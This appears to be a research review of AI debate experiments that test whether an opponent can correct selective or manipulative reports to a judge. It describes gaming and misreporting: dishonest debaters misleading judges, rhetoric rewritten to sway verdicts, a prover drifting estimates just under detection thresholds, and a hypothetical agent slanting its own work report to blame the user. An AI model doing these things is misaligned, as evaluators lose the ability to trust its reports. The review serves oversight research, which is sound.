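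Trials that compare debate with consultancy come closest to testing whether an opponent corrects for one-sided evidence. In most of them, though, both advisers and debaters can also lie in their own words, so the trials don't isolate the effect of selective presentation.

### Quoting from a story the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. The debaters had the whole story and could show the judge short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so both formats had the same limit on text shown to the judge. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to a university debate team.

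When the debaters and consultants were people, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Judges also needed less evidence in debates, which revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

Michael and colleagues recorded the causes of each wrong verdict. In 52% of consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. An opponent could have supplied that evidence. But in 46% of debate errors, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence when it was needed, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. These percentages can overlap because a verdict could have several causes, and they are rough because there were only about 25 errors in each format.

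Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 misled judges in only 13% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human advisers, so an opponent had less deception to correct. GPT-4 was also less able to correct it, because it quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated quotes.

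*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on similar questions. The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive.

| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | Judge with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
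| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Making the arguments more persuasive made AI judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. Training a model on an evaluator's verdicts creates a similar pressure to persuade, although Khan and colleagues only selected among a model's arguments and didn't train it to win.

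Human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished debate. In consultancy, judges' most common error was failing to draw out key quotes from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. Evans and colleagues hoped that further questions would expose selective reports. This result is discouraging, although these advisers didn't have to answer truthfully.

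### Genuine quotes and what debaters say about them

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues varied what the debaters and advisers could present to an AI judge. Some could present only quotes, some only arguments in their own words, and some both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

The quotes-only version comes close to pure selective presentation, because the debaters choose from a true text and add nothing. When the debaters added their own words, the judge had more to read but was less accurate. Those words could have misled the judge by slanting the quotes or by making false claims about the rest of the story, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

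Selection can still do harm. A short story probably contains few passages that support a wrong answer, but an agent that has run a thousand checks can almost always find three that passed.

The quotes also had to be verifiable. Khan and colleagues note that, without this safeguard, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Their AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to.

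### Where the advantage shrinks

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the formats on nine sets of questions. Only three involved a text that the judge couldn't read. In the rest, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones.

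Judges were generally more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not there was a hidden text. The comparison with a judge who answers alone is less favourable:

- When there was a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But all the judges did best when they simply read the text themselves.
- When there was no hidden text, debate gave the two middling judges little or no benefit. It made the strongest judge less accurate than when it answered alone.

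Debate therefore seems to help mainly by revealing evidence that the judge can't otherwise see. This is encouraging for selective reports, where the problem is missing evidence. It also suggests that an evaluator who has time to read the complete log should do so.

Consultancy is an easy format to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. When the text was hidden from the judge, that answer was right 88% of the time. Judges mostly agreed with the adviser, which made them more accurate overall than judges who heard the same model debate an opponent. But they were about as likely to agree when the adviser was wrong as when it was right. Debate judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer, though they also rejected more right ones.

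For training, the second result can matter more than overall accuracy. As an invented example, suppose an agent answers 88 of 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator who hears only the agent accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The evaluator's verdict is correct about 80 times, but right and wrong answers receive the same average reward. Now suppose that, with an opponent, the evaluator accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its verdict is correct only about 78 times, but a right answer now receives twice the average reward of a wrong one. The agent has a better incentive to be right, even though the evaluator makes more errors overall.

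Kenton and colleagues also examined 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong, none of which involved a hidden text. Twelve were logic problems, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In two of the other 12, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Even when an opponent points out what is misleading, the judge still has to understand why it matters.

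### Rewriting one side of a detective debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether manipulative presentation still works when the judge hears from both sides. It used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought them guilty.

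The judges read the debate but not the story. Each side opened by describing the case with facts that favoured its position, then made its accusation and replied to the other side. The researchers told both models to keep to the facts of the story and not to introduce new evidence in their replies.

Each of the four stories had one ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. For each story, they applied four techniques to each side in turn and wrote two versions each time, which produced 64 rewritten debates and 68 debates in total.

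| Technique | What the rewritten side does | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | p-value, corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Repositions earlier information to exploit the weight people give to what they hear first | 9.2 | .315 |
| Overlooked fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | .401 |
| Jargon | Uses technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | .401 |
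| Length | Argues at greater length and adds another supporting reason | 11.1 | .209 |

The analysis covered 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. Overall, the rewriting moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2; p = .002). If an ordinary debate would split the judges evenly, about 59% would choose the rewritten side. No technique had a statistically significant effect on its own, and the four estimates are too uncertain to rank.

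If such verdicts set the reward, an agent could get more reward by changing its style, whether or not it was defending the truth. But Liu and colleagues told the models which techniques to use, so the experiment doesn't show that models would learn to use them through training.

The rewriting also changed the content of some arguments, not just their framing. A false choice between two options is a flaw in the argument itself, and the longer versions gave an extra reason. Jargon is the clearest case of changing the wording but not the facts, and its effect was not significant on its own. The experiment is therefore only partly a comparison of equivalent wordings like the one described earlier.

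Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6-point shift therefore estimates the effect of manipulation that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary slanted writing might have less effect. But an agent in training would go through a similar process, because it would keep using whatever had won before.

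A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's words and left the other side's as they were in the ordinary debate, so the opponent's reply could not point out a new fallacy or translate the jargon into plain language. The experiment shows that hearing an opposing case doesn't cancel the effect of presentation, but it didn't test how well an opponent could correct that effect by answering it directly.

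The experiment also doesn't test omission. Both sides' openings were selective, but they were the same in every version of a story, so they can't explain the shift. To test omission, the researchers would have had to vary which facts one side left out and whether its opponent could supply them.

### Order, attention and evidence

Speaking order had a larger apparent effect than rewriting. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order the same in every version of a story, and that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were harder. In the MNIST game, by contrast, the honest debater did better when it went last.

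The two figures average about 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The cases were chosen to be misleading, and no group judged them without a debate, so we can't tell whether debate helped.

People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. Only 88 participants (30%) correctly named the rewritten side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, participants named a side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

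Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might help, but this comparison can't show that it would, since better judges may pay more attention to it anyway.

### Changing the minds of people and models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured what judges believed before and after a debate. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements, with three short turns per side. Each of the 507 human participants took part in one of five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion. About half began with a mistaken belief about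 the general topic.

People who read a debate on a question they had already answered improved significantly, from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those in the consultancy condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate group finished nine points higher, but it had started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The study is good evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the difference in final accuracy is a less reliable measure of debate's advantage over consultancy.

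AI judges started with much higher accuracy, and the effect of debate on them varied. The table shows the results when the researchers gave the models no beliefs about the topic.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
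| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant, so the title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgements is a little too general. Still, developers can't assume that an AI judge will benefit just because people do. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Having several human judges helped when they voted. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

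The debaters in this study had no evidence hidden from the judge and no source of verified quotes to show. The results therefore concern whether opposing arguments can correct mistaken beliefs, not whether an opponent can reveal what a report left out.

### True evidence for an unstated conclusion

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a slanted view of something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. That debater can honestly prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglect, even though nobody asked the judge to examine the cause.

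This is possible because there is usually more than one good way to prove something. Rules that require each claim to be accurate allow all of these proofs, so the debater making the case (the prover) can choose among them for its own reasons. The opponent may not object, because its reward depends on the stated question. If the bridge is unsafe, disputing the cause of the damage won't help the opponent win.

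An agent could do the same in a report on its own work. Suppose it admits that its program is faulty but describes only the failures that seem to come from the user's instructions. The evaluator correctly concludes that the program is faulty, but may wrongly blame the user and give the agent a better score on the next task.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this in a mathematical model of debate. The prover makes a long series of probability estimates, and the opponent can challenge any of them. The judge checks a challenged estimate by taking its own random samples. Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors. The prover can therefore raise every estimate slightly to hint at one conclusion, or lower every estimate to hint at the other. Small enough changes hardly affect the prover's chance of winning, but the total information they reveal about the hidden conclusion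 can grow in proportion to the number of estimates.

Suppose the correct estimate is 50% at each of 100 steps, the judge tolerates errors of up to 5 percentage points, and the prover always says 52%. No single estimate is far enough off for a challenge to succeed. But an honest prover's errors would fall on both sides of 50%, so a hundred errors in the same direction would be very suspicious.

The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge a persistent drift as well as a single error. The judge then averages the errors over a run of recent steps. Because random errors tend to cancel out, the permitted average error is divided by the square root of the number of steps. Over 100 steps, a tolerance of 5 points becomes 0.5, and the prover's 2-point drift is easy to detect. Holland and colleagues prove that, with this check, an unbiased prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the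 time, while one whose drift is large enough to detect wins at most one time in 150.

The judge must check a whole run of steps instead of one, and a prover can still drift by a smaller amount without being caught. The result also depends on each estimate having a correct value. An argument about a bridge has no correct proportion of evidence about maintenance, so applying the remedy to ordinary reports would again require an agreed neutral selection.

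Holland and colleagues measured how much the debate reveals about the hidden conclusion. They didn't test any judges, so they don't know whether a judge would notice the hint or end up with a false belief. Their result shows that accurate answers to the stated question don't rule out this kind of influence, but it doesn't show how much the influence would affect real evaluators.

### Which conditions the trials met

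The first three columns of the table show how far each trial met the conditions an opponent needs to correct a selective report. The last column shows whether the debaters could also lie.

| Trial | Debaters had evidence hidden from the judge | Judge could verify quotes | Opponent could answer the misleading argument | Debaters had to keep to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
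| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the quotes-only version |
| Kenton and colleagues | In three of nine sets of questions | In the same three | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Told to keep to the story's facts |
| Carro and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |

The trials by Michael, Khan and their colleagues are the best evidence that an opponent can correct omissions. They met all three conditions, and debate usually beat consultancy by a wide margin. But the debaters could lie as well as select evidence, so some of debate's advantage may have come from exposing lies. The stories were also short enough for both sides to know all the evidence, which may not be true of a long research project.

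None of these trials trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, so they can't show what habits such training would teach. Carro and colleagues mention two more recent studies that did use debate in training. Kenton and others (2026) found that it led to less reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the intended task) than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Wells and others found that it improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

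The rule of punishing a debater whenever its opponent exposes something misleading has also not been properly tested. Michael and colleagues deliberately left it out because honest debaters sometimes make mistakes. Their judges still tended to rule against debaters caught in an obvious lie, but a debater can more easily excuse an omission by citing limited space or relevance.

In a more direct test, an agent would receive a log and could make only true statements about it. One group of evaluators would read only the agent's report, and another would also hear from an opponent with the same log. Researchers could compare both groups' verdicts with those of people who had read the whole log. They could then lengthen the log without allowing longer reports, to find the point at which the opponent can no longer make up for what the agent left out.
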